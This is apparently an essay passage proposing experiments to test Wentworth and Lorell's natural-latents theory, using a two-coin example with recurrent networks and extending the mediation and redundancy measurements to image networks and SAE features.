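As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures mediation and redundancy inside a trained network. One reader of Wentworth's work suggested training a network to find natural latents directly. The network would take in several observables, such as parts of a cat picture, and output a latent. Training would penalise any remaining dependence between the observables given the latent, as well as too much information in the latent. Researchers could then check whether different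 networks found the same latent, and whether people recognised it.

Such an experiment would show what networks learn when their training rewards something like naturality. Testing whether ordinary networks contain natural latents requires looking inside networks trained only to predict.

The bag of two bent coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, would be a good first case because the right answer is known. Suppose someone draws a coin and flips it 20 times, and we treat the first ten flips and the last ten as two observables. The coin's identity mediates exactly, and either half leaves only 0.0027 bits of uncertainty about it. The test could then go as follows:

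1. Train two recurrent networks of different sizes to predict each flip from the earlier ones. A recurrent network keeps everything it remembers in one list of numbers, its state, so there is only one place to look.
2. Compare their predictions with each other and with the true probabilities, to check predictive agreement.
3. Record each network's state after ten flips. The state depends only on those flips, so its mediation error is the information they carry about the last ten flips, minus the information the state carries about them. If a network predicts well, its state must nearly mediate.
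4. Try to work out the state from the last ten flips alone. This will probably fail, because the state may record details such as the exact number of heads so far. Then divide the states into two clusters and try to work out the cluster instead. If the clusters show which coin is more likely, their mediation and redundancy errors should each be about 0.01 bits.
5. Let one network read the first ten flips and the other the last ten, and compare their cluster labels. Neither network can copy accidental details from the other's flips, but the labels should still match, with only about 0.02 bits of uncertainty left.

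Networks would probably pass this test, since the problem has such a simple solution, so failure would suggest a fault in the method. The same measurements would be more informative for image networks, with the left and right halves of a photograph as the observables and clusters or SAE features as the candidate latents.

Redundancy is the easier condition to measure in photographs. One can train a program to guess the label from half of a photograph and calculate its average error in bits. The true conditional entropy can't be higher than this error, so if the error is low, the entropy is low too. Mediation is harder, because the two halves share lighting, background and much else that a single label doesn't explain. A program that looks for the remaining dependence may also miss some of it, which would make the mediation error seem smaller than it is.

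A less demanding test would use only one direction of the theorem. If a whole layer of Bob's network comes close to mediating between the two halves, then any label in Alice's network that can be recovered from either half alone should also be recoverable from Bob's layer. The theorem gives no such guarantee for labels that fail the redundancy condition, so they can serve as a comparison. If Bob's layer revealed both kinds of label equally well, redundancy would not explain which concepts the two networks share.

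Researchers could apply the same idea to Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs by checking whether features with low redundancy errors are the ones that recur. They would have to divide each error by the feature's entropy. A feature active in one case out of 10,000 has an entropy of only 0.0015 bits, so its error would be tiny even if neither half of the input contained any information about it.

A negative result for single features wouldn't refute Wentworth and Lorell's account. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that everyday concepts such as cars and trees are complicated structures built from several natural latents, with different conditions for each. To make this prediction testable, they would need to specify the structure of at least one of these concepts before anyone looked for it in a network.
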